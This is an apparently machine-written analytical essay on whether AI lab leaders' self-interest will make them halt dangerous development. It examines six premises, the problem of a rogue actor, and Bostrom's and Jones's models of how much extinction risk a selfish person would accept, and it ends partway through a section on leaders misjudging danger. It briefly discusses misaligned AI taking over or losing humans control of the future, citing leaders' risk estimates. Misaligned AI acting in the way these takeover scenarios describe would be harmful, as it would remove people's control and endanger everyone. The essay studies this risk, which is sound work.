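# Whether the self-interest of AI lab leaders can stop dangerous AI development, and the problem of one actor who proceeds anyway

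## The argument that developers will stop to save themselves

The self-interest argument is that developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will voluntarily halt dangerous projects, because a catastrophe would destroy them along with everyone else. Anyone who rejects this argument can't rely on the companies' own prudence to prevent the worst outcomes, and has to explain who else will restrain the companies and how.

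Frontier developers, or labs, are organisations, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. A lab leader is a person with the formal power to decide what a lab trains or releases. A catastrophe is an outcome that kills most people or permanently removes human control, and so harms the developer too. A rogue actor is anyone who is able to carry out a dangerous project and will not hold back when others do. Such an actor may be malicious, indifferent, desperate or unconvinced of the danger, and could as easily be a government or a company as a criminal.

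### What lab leaders have said about the danger

Several lab leaders have said publicly that their technology could end humanity, yet they continue to build it. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke to the United Nations Security Council. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that Amodei thought badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" and that Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took their message to be that governments could not rely on the companies to prevent disaster. Both executives promised to slow down if they saw a threat. Both companies had released new models within the previous week, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

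Such statements predate OpenAI. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but unlikely to kill everyone, whereas a machine could. By early 2023 he was describing the bad case as "lights-out for all of us" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, have put the odds of disaster at 10% or more. In November 2025 OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "potentially catastrophic" and said that nobody should deploy such systems without a robust way to control them (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race*).

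Some critics dismiss the leaders' warnings as salesmanship. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, respond in an online supplement, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They reply that researchers with no company to promote gave the same warnings years earlier, and that an executive's motive for mentioning a danger has no bearing on whether the danger exists. They also note that the leaders have not warned of extinction consistently; Altman left it out when he listed privacy, disinformation, cybersecurity and other concerns to Congress in 2023. If the critics were right, the self-interest argument would still fail, because leaders who only pretend to be afraid have no fear to hold them back.

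### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The leader shares in the harm.
2. Given that, the gamble is a bad one for the leader.
3. Leaders will see the danger correctly and in time.
4. Stopping lowers the leader's own danger.
5. A leader who wants to stop can make the company stop.
6. The same holds for every actor able to proceed.

Therefore nobody will carry a project through to catastrophe.

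The conclusion needs all six premises, because it can fail if any one of them is false. A leader who would not count the end of humanity as a loss has no reason to fear it (premise 1). Another might dread death and still take the risk, because success would bring enormous wealth or a cure for a fatal illness (premise 2). An honest optimist who misreads the evidence will not foresee the disaster, however much he would want to avoid it (premise 3). If a rival is going to build the same system next year, stopping gains the leader perhaps a year of life (premise 4). And if a chief executive tries to stop and the board replaces him with someone more willing to proceed, development continues (premise 5).

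Premise 6 is of a different kind. The other five describe one leader, and an outsider can look for evidence about that leader in speeches, past decisions and the company's charter. Premise 6 is a claim about everybody with the means to proceed, including people whom no one has yet identified. It also gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose that ten labs could each cause a catastrophe and nine of them stop. The danger has probably fallen, and the world may have gained some time, but the nine have not made themselves nine-tenths safe, because a catastrophe at the remaining lab would kill their people too. One exception is enough to defeat the guarantee. (It is not enough to produce the catastrophe: the exceptional actor might fail, or might build something that turns out to be harmless.)

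Premise 4 also depends on premise 6. A careful leader who suspects that one capable actor will proceed regardless has much less selfish reason to stop, since the danger will arrive anyway. So a rogue actor can weaken the restraint of careful leaders, and the mere expectation of one may have the same effect.

Premise 6 could come true if every capable actor chose to hold back, or if those who would not hold back lacked the means to develop dangerous AI. Self-interest affects only whether actors choose to hold back.

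### The case for expecting restraint

Rohin Shah perhaps stated the argument most clearly in 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said he expected the institutions developing AI to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He estimated a very roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who worry about the far future.

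In Shah's account, fear of death gives developers a motive to stop, and gradual progress gives them the opportunity. He argued that if capabilities grow step by step, AI systems should fail in survivable ways before they fail in fatal ones, and researchers will find and fix the cause of a failure instead of patching the symptom. He gave the example of fairness, where people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly and a large body of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed that particular harm. The example therefore shows a field responding to a problem without stopping.

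Shah's interviewers suggested that competition might push developers to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah doubted this and rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear threat works because one side can hurt the other, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the side that caused it. Even if the United States and China each believed that whoever got there first would "win the universe", he expected significantly less risky behaviour than in an ordinary race, because extinction is worse than losing. He also doubted that the race had a finishing line. He thought capabilities would keep improving, and that the leading side would be somewhat more powerful than its rival but never able to declare the contest over.

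Shah acknowledged that his argument could fail if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. He guessed a 70% chance of doom in that case, though he hardly trusted the number. He still held the main parts of his view in December 2025, when he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he expected people to see the problems coming, with some remaining risk when AI systems become able to take over. His argument supports premises 1 to 4. It assumes that an institution can act on its fear, and it doesn't cover what a person or group outside institutions might do.

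Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put the conclusion more bluntly in June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. At a press event in Paris, he said that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He added that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one, and that turbojets later became extremely reliable. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he argued that no sane company would build the first transatlantic jet and send it over the ocean untested with a thousand people on board, and that AI, like airliners, would become safe through decades of careful engineering.

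LeCun appeals to the ordinary good sense of engineers, which presumably includes the wish to stay alive, though he does not mention fear of death. But his sentence from Paris contains most of the disputed premises. In saying "realize" he assumes that the warning comes in time, and he uses "you" to cover the engineer, the chief executive, the company and every rival at once. He went further on Twitter, saying that the worst that could happen was that nobody would find a way to make such systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them. A commenter quotes this remark under *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there distinguishes saying "there is no threat" from saying "we will see the threat and stop". A person who says the latter ought to support measurements that would reveal the threat, and institutions able to slow the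 work down.

Aviation is a good example of self-interest at work, and 80,000 Hours lists the fact that planes don't crash among the observations that made Shah a little more optimistic in 2023. A pilot dies in a crash along with the passengers, and gains little by taking off in a storm. Training and a long record of accidents have taught pilots what kills people. Staying on the ground removes the danger at once, and a captain has the authority to stay there. The first five premises therefore hold. Nothing like the sixth is needed, because a reckless pilot in another aircraft very rarely kills a careful one. If any crash brought down every plane in the sky, a pilot's careful habits would do far less to protect the pilot and the passengers.

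In a note on LeCun's answer, TIME's editors pointed out that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe. Engineers could learn from those crashes because each one left most people alive. A catastrophe would leave few people or none to learn from it, so Shah's version of the argument works only if smaller failures come first and resemble the catastrophe closely enough for developers to learn from them.

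### Why builders go on building

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why anyone is building AI if the danger is as great as they believe. They give several reasons, which challenge different premises of the argument that developers will stop to save themselves.

The most familiar objection, which is to premise 4, is that someone else will build it anyway. An engineer at OpenAI may think that everyone will probably die, that resigning would change nothing because Google would carry on, and that they can enjoy a very large salary in the meantime. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, said in June 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. He added that even if the outcome were bad, he would like to be alive to see it. This bears on premise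 2, because he seems to weigh curiosity against survival. Yudkowsky and Soares think such game-theoretic explanations contain some truth but that cynics overrate them.

Amodei's reasons are less fatalistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the odds of disaster are not fixed, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and hold back their systems. With many capable actors in the world, it therefore matters a great deal how the work proceeds. A leader who believes this can conclude from self-interest that he is safer building carefully than leaving the field to others. His wish to survive, which should make him stop according to the six premises, then gives him a reason to continue.

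People disagree about how far the race binds anyone. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI did not consider itself locked into a race and had slowed down alone before. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told the same session that the race was a product of the companies' own choices and "not a law of nature". Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that developers began to talk of beating China only after they had started building, as a justification. They say that nobody offered this argument when OpenAI began, and that a person who sincerely feared both losing to China and an AI disaster would at least have raised the idea of a treaty. That complaint was fair in mid-2025, but it has less force now that Amodei and Altman have asked the Security Council for common international testing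 standards, though these would be much weaker than a treaty to stop development.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly dispute premise 3, that leaders will see the danger correctly and in time. Inventors have often harmed themselves through misplaced confidence. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe, and one of Max Valier's experimental rocket engines exploded in 1930 and killed him. Company founders tend to overestimate their chances of success. A whole profession can also get used to a risk. Structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over a bridge's first fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss far higher estimates of the chance of human extinction. Anaesthetists tolerated a death rate of between 1 and 10 per 10,000 for more than two decades because it looked low compared with the rates for surgery, until simple monitoring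 standards cut it about a hundredfold.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders accept the argument that AI will cause extinction without feeling it. In 2015 Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They hear no grief or horror in the joke, and doubt that he was picturing his own friends dead. If they are right, premise 3 has to mean more than it appears to, because a leader can describe the danger accurately to the Security Council and still not "see" it in the sense that would make them stop.

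This is conjecture about other people's minds, and is partly presented as such ("or so we guess"), though it came after conversations with several founders. The historical cases show that clever people sometimes destroy themselves, but not how often, because nobody has counted the inventors who got scared and stopped. Valier's story even gives Shah some support, because Valier's apprentice went on to develop better precautions.

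A few people reject premise 1. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital minds that might replace them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), has asked an audience whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone and took over. Someone with this view would die along with everyone else but would not see that as a harm that should stop the work. Yudkowsky and Soares think this view is rare, but even one person who holds it and has enough resources would be a problem for premise 6.

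Their remaining reason is that people who fear superintelligence are less likely to end up leading labs. In 2015, OpenAI's founders came from the people who had persuaded themselves that things would be fine, not from those who thought superintelligence would be very hard to control. Lab leaders therefore poorly represent humanity's instinct for survival, and a leader who resigns out of fear is likely to have a less frightened successor. This selection is plainly incomplete, since Amodei is among the most openly worried people in the industry and called for slower progress in September 2026, and Altman and Musk supported the call. But premise 6 depends on the least worried actor who is able to proceed, and the others' worry does not change that actor's mind.

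## How much risk of death a self-interested person would accept

Premise 2 is that the gamble is bad for the leader. Whether that is true depends on the odds and on how much he values the prize. The prize might include a fortune, a place in history and, if the most hopeful forecasts are right, several extra centuries of life.

### A gamble for more years

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped to make AI catastrophe an academic subject, has worked out when gambling on superintelligence would lengthen a person's life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that served human interests could cure disease and reverse ageing.

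His simplest model has three quantities. A person has L₀ years left without superintelligence and would have L₁ years if it succeeded, but launching it kills everyone immediately with probability p. Refusing gives L₀ years. Launching gives (1 − p) × L₁ years on average. Launching is therefore the better bet for life expectancy whenever

p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the average for everyone now alive. He sets L₁ at 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if their yearly risk of death always stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Since 1 − 40/1,400 is about 0.97, the gamble raises life expectancy if the risk of death is below 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, the gambler's life expectancy rises from 40 years to 140, even though he has a 90% chance of dying today.

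The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years to the 40 a person would otherwise have left, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

### How far the figure falls

Bostrom doesn't think people value their thousandth year as much as their next one. He notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Economists describe this preference with a concave utility function, in which each extra year adds less value than the year before. Bostrom uses a moderate curve from health economics, in which the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74. For someone with 40 years left who could gain a life of 1,400 years, this lowers the acceptable risk of death only to 93%, because a life 35 times as long is still worth about 14 times as much.

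Impatience matters much more. Suppose a person cares 3% less about each year than about the one before it, apart from the chance of not living to see it. The 40 years are then worth about 18 undiscounted years and the 1,400 about 33, so success less than doubles the value of the person's remaining life. Under Bostrom's formulas, the acceptable risk is 44%, compared with 61% at a discount rate of 1.5% and 32% at 5%. Combining the 3% rate with the concave curve gives 35%, but this rises to 61% if life after success is also twice as good as life now.

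All these figures are for a choice between launching now and never launching. The acceptable risk is lower still for a person who can wait for safer technology. Suppose that safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, and that the person has a 2.5% chance per year of dying from something else while waiting. With no discounting, launching at once is then best only if the risk is below 32%, down from 97%. Someone who faced a 50% risk would do best to wait nearly nine years to launch, until the risk had fallen to 32%.

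The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate speed. If researchers removed only 1% of the risk each year, the same person would gain nothing by waiting. If they removed half of it each year, a four-year wait would be enough. The wait also depends on age. With safety improving at 5% a year, a person who expects to live only ten more years should launch at once at any risk below about 66%.

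So a selfish person of average age would often delay releasing a dangerous system, which partly supports the self-interest argument. But he would still release it at a risk far higher than most engineers would accept. In the example, he waits nine years and then accepts a one in three chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's claims are narrower than a reader might infer from the 97% figure. He averages over the whole living population and says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up sharply once a finished system exists, because researchers can then test it. For many parameter settings, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He also lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm, such as driving the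 work towards less scrupulous developers.

The model also doesn't represent a lab leader. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory", but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper.

### Riches are a weaker reason than longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones first imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. People choose only how long to use it. Jones says he made up the risk figure for illustration.

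A self-interested person should stop taking the risk when a year of life becomes too valuable relative to a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000, about six times the average person's annual consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk of death, continuing is justified until that ratio reaches ten. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly they tire of additional consumption.

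Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, which is called log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. People with log utility would run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling, and people would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. When γ is 3, they would accept a 2% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, none of these three groups would run the AI at all.

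Jones then changes the set-up so that all the danger comes at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking for each of three benefits.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

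For cautious people, infinite wealth is barely better than fast growth because wealth can bring only so much satisfaction. Extra years of life don't have this limit. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At Jones's discount rate of 1%, that makes a life worth a third more, which is enough to justify a 25% risk of death even if nobody gets richer.

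Bostrom and Jones reach a similar conclusion from different starting points. A person with ordinary caution should refuse to take a large risk of death for money, but can rationally accept a one-in-four risk if they believe that success would postpone death by a century or more.

Lab leaders are already rich, which ought to make money an especially weak motive. With γ at 2, Jones's utility function implies that someone who consumes ten times the American average should accept no more than about a 1.4% risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. He raises this only as a possibility, but people who found companies are probably less cautious than most.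 A leader may also want things that money doesn't buy, such as fame, power or the chance to see what happens, and neither model includes these.

### Paying to improve the odds

A person who is willing to accept some risk of death should still be willing to pay to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much people who care only about themselves should spend on making it safer.

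American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. In Jones's central case, however, the risk over ten years is 1%, and spending an entire year's national income on safety would reduce it only to 0.75%. The best level of spending is still 15.8% of national income a year.

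To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the danger, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, the right amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, and about 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1%. One per cent of American output is more than $310 billion a year. In a third of the runs the right amount was nothing, because the danger was small or spending could do little to reduce it. Giving modest weight to future generations raised the average to 18.4%. Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that the right figure was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

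Jones's argument that even selfish people should want far more spent on safety assumes that everyone contributes, so each person is protected by everyone's money. A lab leader deciding alone can't count on others to contribute, which explains why selfish people are not already paying for more safety. If he values his own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the official figure, he should pay up to $100 million to remove a 1% risk of his own death. Removing the same risk for 340 million Americans is worth about $34 trillion at the official rate. A measure that removed this risk for $1 billion would therefore be well worth the money to the public, but it would cost ten times what he should be willing to pay.

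### One death among eight billion

This is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. Under Premise 1, the leader shares in the harm, and in an extinction he certainly does. But his death would be only one of about eight billion, and a selfish leader would not count the others.

A lab leader may not even expect to share in the harm. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, so people could accept a higher risk of building one than they would accept of extinction. A leader who expected to live comfortably after humans permanently lost control would have less to fear than premise 1 suggests.

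Suppose, though, that there is a probability p of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Let d be the value to the leader of the life he would otherwise have, and g the extra value that success would bring him. D and G are the totals of these values for everyone alive, and F is the value of the future generations who would never exist.

| | A selfish leader | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed if | (1 − p) × g > p × d | (1 − p) × G > p × (D + F) |

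In this example, each person's remaining life has a value of 1, and future generations are left out for now. Success is worth one extra lifetime to the leader, who gets wealth and fame as well as the medicine. To everyone else, it is worth a tenth of a lifetime, or about four good years. The chance of catastrophe is 20%.

The leader compares 0.8 × 1 with 0.2 × 1 and goes ahead. Society compares 0.8 × 0.8 billion with 0.2 × 8 billion, or 0.64 billion with 1.6 billion, and would refuse. By going ahead, the leader gains six-tenths of a lifetime on average and costs everyone else the equivalent of 960 million lifetimes. He would accept any risk up to 50%, while society's limit is 9%. If future generations count for as much as everyone now alive, and gain nothing from an early launch that they wouldn't get from a later one, society's limit drops to just under 5%. (A leader who expects a rival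 to launch anyway has a different sum to do, because refusing no longer secures the life he has.)

The numbers in this case are invented, but they illustrate how the gap arises. The leader goes ahead because success brings him ten times as much as it brings other people. His own death is a small part of the total loss, but that doesn't explain his choice, because his life is all he personally has to lose. If everyone gained in the same proportion, his selfish choice would match society's, at least if future generations were left out. This is why population size cancels out of the equation in Jones's first model, where everyone shares alike.

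A second gap, between the interests of living people and those of future generations, remains even if everyone alive shares the benefits equally. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a post on an internet forum, gives an example in which humanity can launch AGI now with a 50% risk of extinction, or in 70 years with a 1% risk. A selfish 55-year-old who waits gets perhaps 15 to 50 more years, and might prefer to launch now for the chance of living for millennia. Anyone who cares about future generations would find that choice appalling, because it risks all of their lives to avoid a 70-year wait.

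Counting future generations doesn't always favour caution, however. When Jones gives more weight to the future and also assumes that AI will halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. This result assumes that society must either accept AI at its present risk or go without it forever. If society can wait for a safer version, later generations can have the longer lives without the present risk, which again favours caution.

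### Children, posterity and the value of a very long life

Hardly anyone is as selfish as the person in these models. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and counts their well-being instead of what they want. Häggström thinks that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would most likely swear and refuse even a 1% chance. He cites no survey, but the guess is plausible and fits Bostrom's own remark about the coin flip.

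Love for one's children supports premise 2 less than one might expect, because living children would share the benefits as well as the danger. A child with 70 years left would still gain life expectancy from a launch with any risk of death below 95%. But she has more time than her parents to wait for a safer launch. If safety improves at 5% a year, the highest risk she would accept for an immediate launch is about 21%, compared with 32% for a person with 40 years left. Bostrom adds that people also love their ageing parents, who have little time to wait, and he suspects that the two attachments roughly cancel out.

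Caring about humanity's survival is different, because the prize doesn't compensate for human extinction. But if the prize really is 1,400 years of life, a person has to care a great deal to turn it down. Someone who counted every year equally would refuse a 10% risk only if humanity's survival mattered to them as much as about 12,200 years of their own life. Some people probably do care that much, and many more would say that no number of years is equivalent. Either way, these people would refuse out of concern for others, which the self-interest argument was supposed to work without.

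Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes such a step. This seems fair, and it follows from the externality, since the people who bear nearly all of the risk have no say in the decision. But it gives a selfish leader no reason to stop. Häggström particularly fears that Amodei will find encouragement in Bostrom's paper, because he believes glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. That is a guess about one man's motives, and Amodei has since called for slower progress.

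A sceptic can also question the benefit. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could stop ageing, or how soon, or whether the treatment would reach everyone, as Bostrom assumes. The last doubt matters much less to a lab leader, who would presumably be among the first to receive it. Ordinary medicine might also provide much of the benefit without the danger. If it raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, an immediate launch would be the better choice under Bostrom's formula only if the risk were below about 8%, again assuming that safety improves at 5% a year. Bostrom agrees that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting for decades.

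People also may not want such long lives. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and further years add little. He replies that extra years seem unattractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people strongly want to keep living, but not of how much risk anyone would accept for another century after living 1,300 years. The curve that Bostrom borrowed from health economics has the same weakness, since researchers can only have fitted it to lives of ordinary length.

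In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. According to the forum post on selfish and altruistic gamblers, a selfish person might refuse the gamble if failure could mean prolonged suffering, although he might also trust himself to commit suicide in time. A leader who feared such an outcome would accept less risk than any of the figures above.

These objections considerably weaken the largest numbers, but doubts about longevity restrain only a leader who shares them. According to Häggström, the central idea of Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Someone who believes that has a selfish reason to proceed that a more sceptical person lacks.

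### Whether private and public interests really diverge

A commenter on the forum post disputes that selfishness is the issue at all, and thinks the real division is between people who give great weight to the far future and people who don't. In this view, a selfish person and a public-spirited person would make much the same choices if both cared mainly about the living. Their remaining disagreements would be about facts, such as how dangerous the technology is, and values, such as how much the unborn count.

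Jones's cancelling population shows that this can be true, but the example requires everyone to gain in the same proportion, have the same tolerance for risk and agree on the odds. Real people differ in all three. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, so no single date suits everyone even among people alive today. A lab leader is further from the average than most people because he would gain wealth and fame that others would not.

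In the numerical case above, both the leader and society would go ahead if the risk were below 9% and stop if it were above 50%, so the leader's self-interest conflicts with everyone else's only between those figures. Amodei and Legg have put the odds of disaster at 10% or more, which falls inside that range, although the range would move if the invented gains were larger or smaller. Outside the range, the decision depends on whether the leader estimates the risk correctly. If the true risk were 60%, a leader who knew it would stop for purely selfish reasons, but one who had persuaded himself that it was 5% would go ahead, sincerely believing that everyone stood to gain.

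## How leaders can misjudge the danger, and why more decision-makers make it worse

Self-interest can lead a lab leader to avoid a danger only if he believes it is real, so the self-interest argument needs premise 3, that leaders will see the danger correctly and in time.

### The leaders' own estimates

People in the industry call their estimate of the chance of an AI disaster "p(doom)". Musk's has ranged from 10% to 20% and Amodei's from 10% to 25% (Shontell, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, 2026). Amodei gave the 25% figure in September 2025, when he told a conference that this was the chance of the future going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Altman refused to give a number in July 2026 (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). In September he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate.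 He added that companies should act as though the risk were intolerable, "whether it's 10 or eight or six" (Prothom Alo, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”*).

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI systems on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that month. In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a lecture in which he gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) would stop people from living normally, because they would be dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. He also said that building AI by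 the fastest and easiest route would make a takeover "something like a coin flip".

These numbers are hard to compare because they describe different events over different periods. Amodei's estimate covers any very bad future. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Christiano's 10% is for a single year, and if that yearly risk lasted for five years, the total risk would be 41%. No one can check who is right, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to score the forecasts against.

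Even people close to the same company disagree about the danger. Altman says that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable and that OpenAI has never taken such a risk, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* (Astra is OpenAI's flagship model). Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. They could both be right, since Altman was describing what the company had done and Christiano where it was heading, but they are very unlikely to agree on how much danger lies ahead.

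### Wanting to believe

Motivated reasoning is the habit of accepting evidence for what one hopes is true and looking for flaws in the rest. A lab leader has good reason to hope that his product is safe. But leaders don't clearly give lower estimates of the danger than informed people outside the companies, as they would if hope simply lowered their figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is about the same as Musk's range and close to Amodei's.

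The hope may instead affect what leaders believe about themselves. A leader who puts the risk at 20% can keep building if he thinks it would be 30% without him. Altman told Fortune that companies must avoid taking any such risk, "and I believe we can". He is quicker to see wishful thinking at other labs. According to Mint, he gets nervous when he hears that people there consider alignment sufficiently solved because their model is "a nice guy".

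Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, thinks that many leaders see the danger well enough. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He also says that many people at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes, whereas Anthropic understands them and is "locked in a race to get there first". This is one man's report of private conversations, but if it is accurate, premise 3 fails at OpenAI and holds at Anthropic, and both companies keep building.

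Research on chief executives in other industries gives firmer evidence that having something to lose doesn't cure overconfidence. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate identified overconfident chief executives partly by whether they held on to stock options in their own companies when a cautious person would have cashed them in. These executives had their own fortunes at stake, but this did not make them careful, because they expected to win. Their odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher than those of other chief executives, and share prices fell further when they announced their deals.

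Only part of this carries over to AI. Takeover bids are familiar decisions, and an executive who overrates his skill at running another firm won't necessarily underrate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Malmendier and Tate compared chief executives with one another, so their result doesn't show that chief executives are more overconfident than other people. The most likely parallel is a leader who accepts that the technology is dangerous but overrates his own ability to manage it.

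Executives are poor at judging their own uncertainty too. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked senior finance executives for ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. The executives made this error even though they could compare such forecasts with actual returns every year. Lab leaders can't check their estimates of extinction risk against the outcome until it is too late for the correction to be useful.

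### Who stays and who leaves

Selection can make leaders too optimistic even if nobody is deceiving themselves. Suppose five equally able people could run a lab, and their honest estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%. Suppose also that the average of these estimates, 20%, is correct. If the two most worried people refuse the job, the average among the remaining three is about 12%.

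By June 2025, at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Coxon's resignation is a later example. Ten is a small fraction of these companies' staff, though, and nobody can count the people who were too worried to apply.

Some people join or stay at AI companies even though they take the danger seriously. Hubinger stays at Anthropic although he believes that AI could kill everyone, and Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thought the company could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. Wilkins finds this baffling and asks why someone with such beliefs doesn't spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. Christiano presumably thinks he can do more good inside. So the companies keep people who think their own presence reduces the danger, as well as people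 who think the danger is small. The first group may estimate the risk accurately and still overestimate how much they can reduce it.

This kind of selection is hard to correct from within a company. A pessimist who joins corrects the bias if his advice prevails, but if he loses the argument he can resign, which leaves the company as optimistic as it was before he joined.

### No line at which to stop

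A leader might also reach a catastrophe in steps, none of which looked reckless at the time. If each new model carried a 1% risk of disaster, 20 releases would carry a combined risk of about 18%. Someone who would never accept that risk all at once could take it on without noticing, because each release is only slightly more alarming than the last one, which turned out fine.

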